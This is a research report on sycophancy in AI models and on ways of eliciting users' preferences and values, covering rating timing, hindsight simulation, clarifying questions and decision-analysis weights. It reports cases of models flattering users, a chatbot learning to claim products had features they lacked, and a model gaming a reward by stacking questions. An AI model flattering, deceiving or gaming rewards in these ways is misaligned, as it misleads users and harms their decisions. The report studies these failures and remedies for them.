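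Before its release, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two replies, and how much people use the product. These all measure approval, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that a model had learned to win approval in the wrong way. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

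Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and would block a launch over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even when user metrics looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to try new models on volunteers first. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but did not explain how it would measure that.

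### Why approval can come too early

A user who presses thumbs-up after a reply about the job has not yet moved, negotiated or told their partner anything. The rating therefore depends on what the user expects to happen, and the reply can change those expectations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, build their analysis of RLHF on this point. In simplified form:

value the user expects = b₁U₁ + b₂U₂ + … + bₙUₙ

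value on average in reality = p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + … + pₙUₙ

U is what each possible outcome is worth to the user, b is how likely the user thinks that outcome is after reading the reply, and p is how likely it really is. Suppose the partner will either settle happily in the new city, worth 10 to the user, or leave, worth −10. If the two outcomes are equally likely, moving is worth 0 on average. A reply that convinces the user that the partner has a 90% chance of settling happily raises the value they expect to 8 without changing the real odds.

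Replies that leave people more optimistic tend to score higher, so training on immediate ratings makes them more common, even if the assistant has no intention to deceive. Liang and colleagues describe this as an instance of Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

Users may also enjoy agreement for its own sake, regardless of the outcome they expect. Several recent experiments have tried to distinguish how much people like agreeable advice from how it affects them.

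### What experiments on agreeable advice found

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 American participants. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real dispute from their own lives over eight rounds with a model that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants often called the affirming models "objective" or "fair", so asking users to rate an answer's objectivity might not stop ratings from favouring affirming replies.

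The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. *Science* published the study in March 2026, and the models it tested for sycophancy, including GPT-4o, are no longer current.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal topics every other day for three weeks with an agreeable, neutral or challenging model, or to use no model. The neutral model presented several perspectives without taking a side. Participants with the agreeable model felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those with the neutral one. But over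 the three weeks they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with others as before.

Two of their other experiments help explain what people are rating. In one, 391 people discussed a situation from their own lives with either an agreeable or a neutral model. They gave the agreeable model much higher marks for emotional support and for making them feel good about themselves, but not for information or new perspectives. In the other, 500 people tried all three kinds of model without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model more often said it gave the most objective advice. A developer who saw only the choices might conclude that the agreeable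 model gave better advice.

Feeling understood is a benefit, and some users want it more than advice. Ratings may also depend more on whether an assistant contradicts users than on whether it flatters them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated a deliberately objective assistant lower on respect than a strongly sycophantic one (3.66 versus 4.47). The ordinary assistant scored about as well as the sycophantic ones on respect, satisfaction and trust. The objective assistant was also more likely than the ordinary one to leave people less confident in their opinions, which is sometimes what good advice should do.

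Ratings from real use support the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that did not reflect their own values. Examples include Claude pronouncing a user's partner "toxic" and writing a user's romantic messages word for word. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up than average.

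Some users who sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", but they weren't necessarily the same users who had pressed thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the high ratings may reflect a robust wish to hand over decisions. If so, the ratings would reflect a real preference, though perhaps one that conflicts with the users' other values.

An assistant can get good ratings without giving users lasting benefit, even when nobody sets out to make it agreeable. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had people from a representative British sample of 2,302 talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, careers or relationships. Later, 75% of those people reported following its advice, but the advice had no significant long-term effect on their well-being compared with casual conversation.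 Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* adds that the researchers followed up after two weeks, which is too soon to judge a change of career. In a month-long experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a model that sought a personal relationship with users improved their mood during conversations more than one that avoided it. This benefit shrank with repeated use and did not lead to better psychological or social health.

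People can also approve of advice without acting on it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a real donation decision with a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants judged the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the groups. High ratings for agreeable advice are therefore weak evidence that it helped, though they don't prove that it did harm.

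### Rating an answer after its consequences

If users rate too early, a developer could ask them later. Liang and colleagues tested this idea by simulating the consequences instead of waiting for them. In their main setting, a chatbot advises a shopper who wants a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but can't see which products have it. A larger language model plays the shopper and chooses what to buy. It is then shown whether the product meets the requirement, and only after that picks the better of two conversations. The researchers call training on these judgements reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

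The study compared training with hindsight to ordinary RLHF, in which the simulated user judged the chatbot's advice before learning the outcome. As ordinary training went on, user satisfaction rose while the real usefulness of the advice fell. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. In an example about televisions, the version trained with hindsight correctly said that none of them had 8K resolution.

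The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and could return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
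| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1 for usefulness, and buying nothing scored 0. On average, people advised by the first chatbot would have done better to buy nothing. Immediate ratings barely reflected this, differing by only 0.05 points between the two chatbots. For the first chatbot, immediate satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how useful the decision was.

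The job offer is much harder to judge in hindsight than a television. The consequences may take years to appear, and the user sees only the consequences of the choice they made. Someone who is unhappy in the new city can't know whether they would have been happier at home. Good advice can also turn out badly through bad luck. Users may also forget what the assistant told them, or come to value different things after a few years in a new place.

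Simulation avoids the delay. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulation doesn't have to be perfectly accurate to remove the chatbot's incentive to mislead, as long as it predicts outcomes without seeing the chatbot's reply. The reply then can't make the predicted outcome look better. But the simulated user still has to judge whether the outcome is good. In the shop example, it can judge by the stated requirement. In the job example, the judgment depends on how much the real user cares about their career and their partner, which is what the developer hoped to learn from the rating.

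## Does rater feedback discourage assistants from asking, and can training reverse it?

An assistant could find out how much a user cares about their career and their partner by asking. Suppose one candidate reply to the job question asks what the partner would lose by moving, and another proposes the trial year. A rater comparing the two sees advice only in the second. The rater can't answer for the user, and the comparison ends before the assistant could use an answer. The rating therefore doesn't reflect any better advice the question might have led to.

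In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that assistants guess what ambiguous requests mean because raters who judge single replies may prefer "complete but presumptuous answers" to clarifying questions. An earlier study had looked for such an effect.

### Questions before and after preference training

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared models with people who were supporting, teaching or persuading someone in conversation. They took 100 conversations of each kind and had a model write a replacement for each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, given the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then sorted the human and model messages into types that included clarifying and follow-up questions. A clarifying question checks what the other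 person meant, as when a pupil says she is the leader of her class and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up question takes the meaning as understood and asks for more, such as whether someone is happy about their new job.

In the emotional support conversations, 27.9% of the human supporters' messages were follow-up questions and 3.1% were clarifying questions. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 10.8% and zero. In language lessons, the model asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did, but only 0.6% of its messages were clarifying questions, compared with 3.8% of the teachers' messages.

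To see whether training was responsible, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, to imitate example conversations and then applied DPO to a set of machine-generated preferences. They saved ten versions along the way and measured how well each agreed with the human supporters about where to ask a question. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement fell during DPO, and its correlation with the number of training steps was −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.70 for follow-ups. Imitation training showed no such trend.

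These correlations concern where the model asked, not how often. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of messages before DPO to 16.0% after it, while clarifying questions went from 0.5% to 0.9%, a change well within the margin of error. For clarifying questions, kappa was 0.12 before DPO and 0.10 after it, with margins of error larger than either figure. A correlation of −0.78 therefore indicates a fairly steady decline, but possibly a very small one. Shaikh and colleagues found similar declines in models that other researchers had trained on human ratings.

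In the preference data, only 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. This is consistent with judges marking questions down, although the answers with questions may have lost for other reasons. The example conversations used for imitation also seldom contained questions, so a model could learn to answer without asking even before anyone rated its answers.

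### How often newer models ask

In real chat logs, too, users ask most of the questions. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) found that users in two large collections asked 15.6 times more follow-up questions than the assistants did. Some imbalance is natural because users come for help, but the ratio was only 1.7 when the assistants were human.

Models may fail to ask for clarification even when they can detect that a request is unclear. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. A question like "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because each film version has a different answer. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When just given the question, even the models that asked most sought clarification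 in only about 5% of ambiguous cases. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because most of the models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, tested more recent models on requests adapted from a commercial assistant's traffic. They removed information from complete requests, so they knew exactly what was missing. For instance, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to 10.8% of the vaguest requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.6%. All three models now have successors. The test counts a question as the right response to every vague request, though a user might sometimes prefer a sensible guess that they can correct.

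Models ask more in some other settings. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) examined 300 sessions in which models worked on long office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Frequent asking did not guarantee good results, since GPT-5.2 successfully completed only 3% of its sessions and Claude 11%. Some products are now designed to ask, and *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites documentation for OpenAI's deep research tool and Anthropic's software for building agents.

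Preference training can also make an assistant ask too many questions. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model learned to raise its score by stacking several questions in one reply, whether the researchers trained it on single replies or on whole simulated conversations. A reward model may therefore overrate or underrate questions, depending on the ratings it was trained on. In either case, a score based on how a question looks is a poor measure of whether the user's answer would help.

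### PrefDisco: models that asked and still missed

Besides asking, an assistant must choose useful questions and act on the answers. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested these abilities in 21 models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude that are no longer current. It took 100 problems from each of ten existing tests of mathematics, logic, science, medicine and social reasoning, and paired each problem with ten invented people, making 10,000 cases.

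Each invented person had hidden preferences about how the answer should be presented, weighted by importance. One person with a medical question might want plain language and reassurance, while another might want clinical terms and not care about sympathy. A language model played the user, answering the assistant's questions but volunteering nothing. Each conversation lasted at most five turns.

Every model worked under three conditions. It answered without knowing anything about the user, answered after asking questions, or answered with the full list of preferences in front of it. A judge model graded each answer against the hidden preferences, and Li and colleagues calculated:

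gap closed = 100 × (score after asking − generic score) / (score with full list − generic score)

Suppose a generic answer scores 3.0 and an answer written with the full list scores 4.0. If the model asks its questions and then writes an answer that scores 3.2, it has closed 20% of the gap. If its answer scores 2.9, the result is −10%, and the user would have been better off with the generic answer.

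The result was negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29.0%), though six of these failures were trivial, at less than one point below zero. Even the best combination, Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics, closed only 40% of the gap.

Although instructed to find out what the user preferred, the models asked only 1.42 questions on average (the paper's results section gives 1.48). Answers tended to fit the user's preferences better when the models asked more questions, with a correlation of 0.445. When Li and colleagues forced the models to ask two, four or eight questions, the extra questions improved the fit on social reasoning but worsened it on mathematics and science, so asking more would not have solved the problem.

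Part of the difficulty was using the preferences. Models got 65.2% of the problems right when they ignored the user, 61.8% when they had the full list of preferences, and 60.1% when they had to ask. Most of the loss therefore occurred even when they didn't need to ask.

PrefDisco provides little evidence about values because, as Li and colleagues write, it tests "communication preferences rather than content preferences". In this report's terms, the models had to build a preference profile, not a value profile. In the job example, such a test could show whether the assistant learned that the user likes short answers, but not whether it learned that they put loyalty above achievement.

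The simulated users are another weakness. A language model decided which preferences mattered for each problem, and in a check on 20 cases its decisions matched the majority of three human annotators only 61.5% of the time. Half of the listed preferences were meant to be relevant, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Some models may have lost marks for not asking about things a real person would not have cared about.

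### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi's remedy is to continue the conversation before raters judge it. The assistant produces several candidate replies, some of which are direct answers and some questions. Each rater answers the questions according to what they would have meant by the original request, sees the assistant's final answer, and judges whether it is the one they wanted. The developer then ranks the candidates by how many raters each satisfied.

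Suppose five people ask the same question about football, three meaning the American game and two meaning soccer. A direct answer about the American game satisfies three of them. Asking which game they mean, then answering each person accordingly, satisfies all five, so the method favors asking. If all five had meant the American game, both replies would have satisfied everyone. The method breaks ties in favor of the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

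The researchers simulated the raters, using factual questions to which several annotators had already given answers. They scored the models by F1, a measure out of 100 of how well the final answers matched the ones that different users expected. With Llama 3 as the starting model, the results were:

| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Answers directly | 24.8 |
| Always asks first, imitating example questions | 31.5 |
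| The same, then trained on questions that an ordinary reward model ranked | 30.9 |
| The same, then trained on questions ranked by the final answers | 36.5 |

The ordinary reward model, trained on judgements of single replies, did not help here. It helped somewhat with two other starting models, but less than ranking by final answers did. This is fairly good evidence that single-reply ratings are bad at identifying useful questions. It doesn't test whether those ratings favour answers over questions, because the reward model compared questions only with other questions.

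The simulated user also knew the expected answer, which a real person asking a factual question usually doesn't, and this may have inflated the scores. Even on unambiguous questions, where there was nothing to clarify, F1 rose from 31.2 for direct answers to 42.9 for the best model that always asked. The simulated user's replies may have contained hints, although the researchers removed any that gave the answer itself.

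The tie rule had limited success. Zhang, Knox and Choi trained another version of Llama 3 to decide whether to ask. It asked in 57% of cases and had an F1 of 29.1, well below the version that always asked. In a similar test with Llama 2, the model's decisions matched 53.7% of human labels of which questions were ambiguous. Asking at random at the same rate matched 52.1%. The model was better at predicting when its own direct answer would be correct.

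### Learning from successful questions

In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a model on its own best conversations. They invented 110 people with short biographies and paired them with everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview. For each pair, GPT-4 read the biography and wrote an ideal answer. The model in training saw only the request and held ten short conversations with another model playing the person.

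The researchers kept whichever of the ten conversations led the original model to assign the ideal answer the highest probability. They retrained the original model on the questions from those conversations and on its own answers written after them, then repeated the process with other people and requests. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to the original's in 72% of cases, or 62% to 65% when a different model played the user.

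The training had to include the answers as well as the questions. When Andukuri and colleagues trained on the questions alone, the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. Training on GPT-4's ideal answers also failed. They contained details from the biography that had never come up in the conversation, so the model learned to make up facts about the user.

STaR-GATE teaches a model which questions to ask, but teaches it little about when to stop. The researchers set the length of each conversation at random, from one to three turns, and did not penalize extra questions. The ideal answers also affect which questions count as good. One invented user, Zara, is an astrophysicist who likes sailing and receives mysterious letters. GPT-4's ideal answer on preparing for an interview mentions the sailing and the letters. A question about her hobbies would make that answer more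 likely, but would probably do little to help her prepare.

### Rewards over whole conversations

A developer can also reward the assistant for how an entire conversation turns out. *CollabLLM* (2025) introduced a reward that scores each reply by simulating ways the conversation could continue and judging the results. A question can then score highly even though it contains no advice.

A single reward at the end of a conversation is harder to learn from. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) explains, before proposing a probabilistic method, that such a reward does not show which questions were informative. If an assistant asks the user about their salary, their partner's work and their favourite colour, and then gives good advice, all three questions share the credit.

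Zhang, Bao and colleagues' method, DialogGRPO, gives each question its own score. Before training, a stronger model that knows the missing information maps out many possible conversations. At each point it proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers them. A whole conversation earns a score for how well the final answer covers what the user wanted, minus a penalty for each turn. Each question then receives:

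question score = average score of the conversations that follow + bonus for facts learned immediately

A question that brings out nothing new gets the average follow-on score at that point, minus the penalty for a turn. In an example with invented numbers, the penalty is 0.05 and the bonus is 0.1 per fact. Asking what the partner objects to brings out one fact, and the conversations that follow average 0.70, so it scores 0.80. Asking about the new office brings out two facts, but the conversations that follow average only 0.50, so it scores 0.70. Asking for the user's favourite colour brings out nothing useful, so it gets the average follow-on score of 0.60 minus 0.05, or 0.55. Training makes the first question more likely than the others, even though the second brings out more facts immediately.

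Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested the method on the model Qwen3.5-27B and recorded how often each version asked a question:

| Version | Purpose unclear | Purpose and details unclear | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Instructed to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained to imitate the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

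An instruction made the model ask many more questions, but it asked almost as often when no information was missing. Training taught it to ask when it needed information and to refrain otherwise. Imitation alone achieved nearly all of this restraint, so the restraint probably came mostly from the training conversations, which stop once a classifier judges that the assistant knows enough. Training on the question scores brought a smaller improvement in what the model asked and in how well its answers covered the user's needs.

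The habit carried over only partly to a separate set of ambiguous factual questions, where DialogGRPO raised the rate of asking from 1.1% to 16.3%. The researchers consider their main results an upper bound because the simulated user always cooperated, whereas real people give partial answers, change the subject or decline to answer.

Other methods reward the question directly. *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses fixed scores in the information-gathering part of a conversation. The model loses 2.0 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking a question that covers nothing on a list of missing items. It gains 0.8 for a question that covers at least one item and 1.0 for one that covers them all. The 0.8-point penalty discourages idle questions, but the top score could encourage a model to pack everything into one long question.

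*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) had a model judge whether each question addressed the missing information and moved the task forward instead of repeating earlier points. On bookings and similar tasks, completion rose from about 26% to 46% without longer conversations, even though the reward did not include completion. The assistant in *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler check. It searches its stored profile of the user and asks only if it finds nothing relevant.

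### What people think after the whole exchange

These training experiments used simulated users, and most of them concerned facts, task details or presentation. They don't show how real people judge an assistant that asks questions, which depends on more than the effort of answering. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds or finding a flat. Half the participants received a recommendation immediately, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences and then received a recommendation based on their answers.

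Participants who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. This fits the explanation that questions get low ratings when raters judge a single reply because they never see what comes next. However, no group in the study rated a question on its own. Participants may also have liked the recommendations better because the recommendations suited them.

But two of the three recommendations each person received broke a requirement stated in the instructions. Zheng and colleagues found that people who had answered questions spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. Ratings collected at the end of a conversation could therefore reward an assistant for asking questions even when its recommendation was wrong. Participants were also more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered.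 For example, someone who had just said whether they wanted to install a smart lock themselves might see that the recommendation matched their answer and overlook that the lock would arrive too late.

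## What kinds of question bring out a person's values?

Most people can say right away whether they want to install a smart lock themselves, but someone choosing between a better job and a partner's wish not to move may not know what matters most to them. Their answer will depend partly on how the assistant asks. The table gives an example of each of six forms of question for the user with the job offer.

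| Form | Example | What an assistant can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questionnaire | "How similar are you to someone to whom it is important to be dependable?" | Priorities on a standard list, but nothing about this decision |
| Self-written statement | "Describe what matters to you here." | Whatever the user already knows and thinks to mention |
| Open question | "What do you hope the new job would change?" | Considerations nobody listed in advance |
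| Yes-or-no question | "Would you want the job if it paid no more than your present one?" | The user's position on one point |
| Concrete case to judge | "A woman works abroad for two years while her husband stays behind. Was she right to go?" | A verdict on a whole situation, but not the reason for it |
| Forced trade-off | "Would you give up $5,000 a year to be home every night?" | How much of one thing the user would give up for another |

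On a questionnaire such as Schwartz's, a user can rate achievement and caring equally high without revealing which would give way.

Users who are asked for a written statement of their values have to write it without help, and the result may be too vague to act on. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) calls a description soft when it has several defensible interpretations. A user who asks for "a stable life" might mean a steady income, a lasting relationship or staying in the same town. Holter and colleagues point out that people may be unable to say what they mean at first, and may notice the relevant distinctions only when they see their description applied.

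Concrete cases have the opposite weakness. The verdict is clear, but many things could explain it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. A person would guess that the student likes small classes, but a standard preference model has no built-in reason to favour that explanation over alphabetical order. Asking the user to trade one thing off against another narrows the possible explanations, although the user may find the choice unpleasant or artificial.

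### GATE: five minutes of questions

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) compared several of these forms. In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model writes each new question after reading the user's earlier answers. The model wrote open questions in one version, yes-or-no questions in another, and made-up cases for the user to judge in a third. Other participants wrote a statement of their preferences instead.

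The 388 participants worked in three domains: some said which online articles they would like to read, others said when (if ever) it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and others said which strings of text look like valid email addresses. In the article domain, two more groups rated articles that the model had not written. Each combination of method and domain had 19 to 31 participants, who each had up to five minutes.

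Participants then judged cases they had not seen. GPT-4 read what each person had said and estimated the probability that they would answer yes to each case. If it estimated 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers compared these scores with GPT-4's scores when it knew nothing about the person. They also calculated a second measure that gave credit for learning quickly.

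In the article and moral domains, all three kinds of question gave better predictions than having no information about the user. With email addresses, only the invented cases gave a statistically significant improvement. GATE's questions gave better predictions than written statements in six of ten settings, or seven of ten when speed counted. Three kinds of question in three domains would make nine settings, and the paper does not explain the tenth. Yes-or-no questions gave better predictions than written statements in every domain, but the sample in the moral domain was too small to establish that any kind of question was better than a statement.

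People generally found answering the questions less mentally demanding than writing a statement, or about equally so. Yes-or-no questions and cases were the easiest. People also said the questions raised things they hadn't thought of, more so when the topic was email addresses or stealing bread than when it was articles.

People tended to overrate the statements they wrote. In the moral domain, they rated how well their statements covered their preferences at 5.4 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 4.8 afterwards. For articles, the rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9. One participant in the email domain wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk", then accepted an address ending in .edu. In that domain, GPT-4 predicted slightly worse with people's statements than with no information, though this may be noise.

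The user with the job offer could easily make the same kind of mistake. They might write "I would never put money before my relationship." But when shown a case in which a couple lives apart for six months to clear their debts, they might think the couple's decision is sensible.

GATE provides good evidence that a few minutes of questions can work, but limited evidence about values. Its moral domain covered a single act, all the participants were English speakers in the United States, and the model dates from June 2023. Li, Tamkin and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4 playing invented people. These simulations predicted fairly well which methods would work for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgements, so later tests on simulated users can't establish whether the methods work for values either.

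### What a longer interview missed

A newer experiment used stronger models and far more time. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a model interview 46 adults. It asked each person ten open questions about different areas of their psychology, then three to five follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas in which values conflict, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers.

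| What GPT-5 used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| The ten open questions and answers | 39.5% |
| The whole interview | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |

Guessing the most common answer among the other participants scored 40.7%. With only 46 people, the study can't rule out a small benefit from the interview, but a benefit of more than about three percentage points is unlikely. Tailoring the follow-up questions didn't help either. Among 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-up questions, GPT-5 scored 40.2% with the tailored questions and 39.4% with the fixed ones.

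To find out why, Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The interviews did contain information about personality, since the follow-up questions raised GPT-5's success rate at identifying people's self-reported personality type from 33% to 54%. People had described their fears, relationships and ways of coping, but seldom what they would do when two obligations conflicted. No human checked Claude's judgments, although a model from another company agreed with 91% of them.

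An interview like this might reveal that the user with the job offer is loyal, ambitious and nervous about change, but someone with all three traits could either take the job or turn it down.

GATE's questions were much closer to what it tested. It asked about stealing bread and then predicted judgements about stealing bread. Blair and colleagues also kept their questions close to the decision in their study of self-driving cars. Each of the nine participants spent about 18 minutes in a reflective dialogue. Models built from the dialogues predicted later judgements with 65% accuracy, compared with 53% for a baseline system. With so few participants, the true gain could be from 4 to 27 percentage points.

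Similarly, Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios that force a trade-off like the one the person faces, and questions about what people have done rather than what they consider ideal. Their own fixed questions were partly of this kind, asking for example about a forced compromise, but didn't improve predictions. Su and colleagues suggest that questions need to be even closer to the trade-off the person faces, but nobody has yet tested this on the same people and dilemmas.

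### Letting people correct what a model infers

The largest of the newer experiments combined forced choices with statements in plain language. Wojtowicz and colleagues gave 450 people 20 pairs of actions from moral dilemmas and asked which action in each pair was "more ethical or understandable". Another 449 people chose between films. A language model had already generated ten considerations that might matter in each domain, such as social harmony, tradition and privacy for the dilemmas.

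After each choice, some participants saw what the model would infer about them on three of the considerations. One group could confirm or remove each inference, and another could change its strength on a five-point scale. In the job example, a user who preferred the trial year might be told that they put achievement first, and remove that inference because their real reason was being able to change their mind.

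Using the ten considerations at all made predictions 8.1 percentage points more accurate for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films, compared with using ten arbitrary dimensions. The participants' corrections then had these further effects:

| Form of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Adjust the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

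The corrections seemed to help most after the first few choices, when the model had little other information. But how much people liked the result was a poor guide to its accuracy. Film viewers who could confirm or remove inferences clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to one based on their choices alone, even though it predicted their later choices no better. Even if the job-offer user agrees with a summary of their values, the assistant still has reason to test it on a case or two.

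### Working out weights from trade-offs

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with conflicting advantages, have a more exact way of using trade-offs. They give each option a score:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v is the option's score in one respect, from 0 for the worst of the available options to 100 for the best. Each w is the weight the user gives that respect, and the weights add up to 1. The weights are hard to find. If an analyst asks how important money is, the user can only answer in general, and the question doesn't specify how much money is at stake.

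Swing weighting avoids this problem by asking about the actual difference between the worst and best options. Suppose, with invented figures, that the job-offer user faces these options (the v for each is in brackets):

| Option | Extra pay a year | Nights together each week | Partner's job and friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move together | $10,000 (100) | 7 (100) | Left behind (0) |
| Take the job for a trial year, home at weekends | $6,000 after travel and rent (50) | 2 (0) | Kept (100) |
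| Stay and negotiate a rise | $2,000 (0) | 7 (100) | Kept (100) |

The analyst asks the user to imagine an outcome with everything at its worst level, with $2,000, two nights a week together, and a partner who has left job and friends behind. The analyst then asks which one of these the user would raise to its best level if they could raise only one. That improvement, called a swing, gets 100 points, and the user gives the other swings points in proportion.

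An ambitious user might give 100 points to pay, 60 to the partner's job and friends, and 40 to nights together. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Moving together then scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 100 = 70, the trial year scores 55, and staying scores 50. A user who gave 100 points to the partner's job and friends, 60 to nights together and 40 to pay would get 50 for moving together, 60 for the trial year and 80 for staying.

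The analyst can also check the weights by turning them back into a trade-off. The ambitious user gave 100 points to an extra $8,000 and 40 points to five more nights a week with their partner, which implies that the five nights are worth $3,200 a year. If that sounds wrong to the user when they hear it, they should revise the points.

The weights also depend on which options are available. Suppose the present employer would pay $9,000 more. The options now range only from $6,000 to $10,000, so the ambitious user, whose values haven't changed, would give the pay swing about 50 points instead of 100. Staying now scores 92, moving 60 and the trial year 40. An assistant that had stored "pay: 0.5" as a fact about this user and reused it regardless of the sums involved would overstate how much the remaining difference in pay matters to them.

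The method assumes that people have stable weights and that the advantages add up. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of decisions about who should receive a kidney, notes that standard methods of eliciting moral preferences also assume stability, and often the same kind of addition. Some people don't reason this way. The user may regard the partner's consent as a condition of moving, so that no amount of pay makes up for its absence. If the assistant insists on a number, the user's answer will be misleading.

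### Evidence from medical decisions

Predicting someone's choices is different from helping them choose well. Medical researchers have studied how to help patients choose since at least the 1980s, because the best treatment often depends on what the patient cares about. They use exercises called values clarification methods, which include rating scales, lists of pros and cons, trade-off questions and open discussion. *Clarifying values* (Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the evidence and could not identify a single best design.

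A later review, *Clarifying Values* by Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), covered randomised trials of 43 such exercises. Eleven trials measured the share of people whose decision conflicted with their stated values, and the exercises reduced it by four percentage points (plus or minus two). They also slightly reduced decisional conflict, which includes feeling uncertain, uninformed or unclear about one's values.

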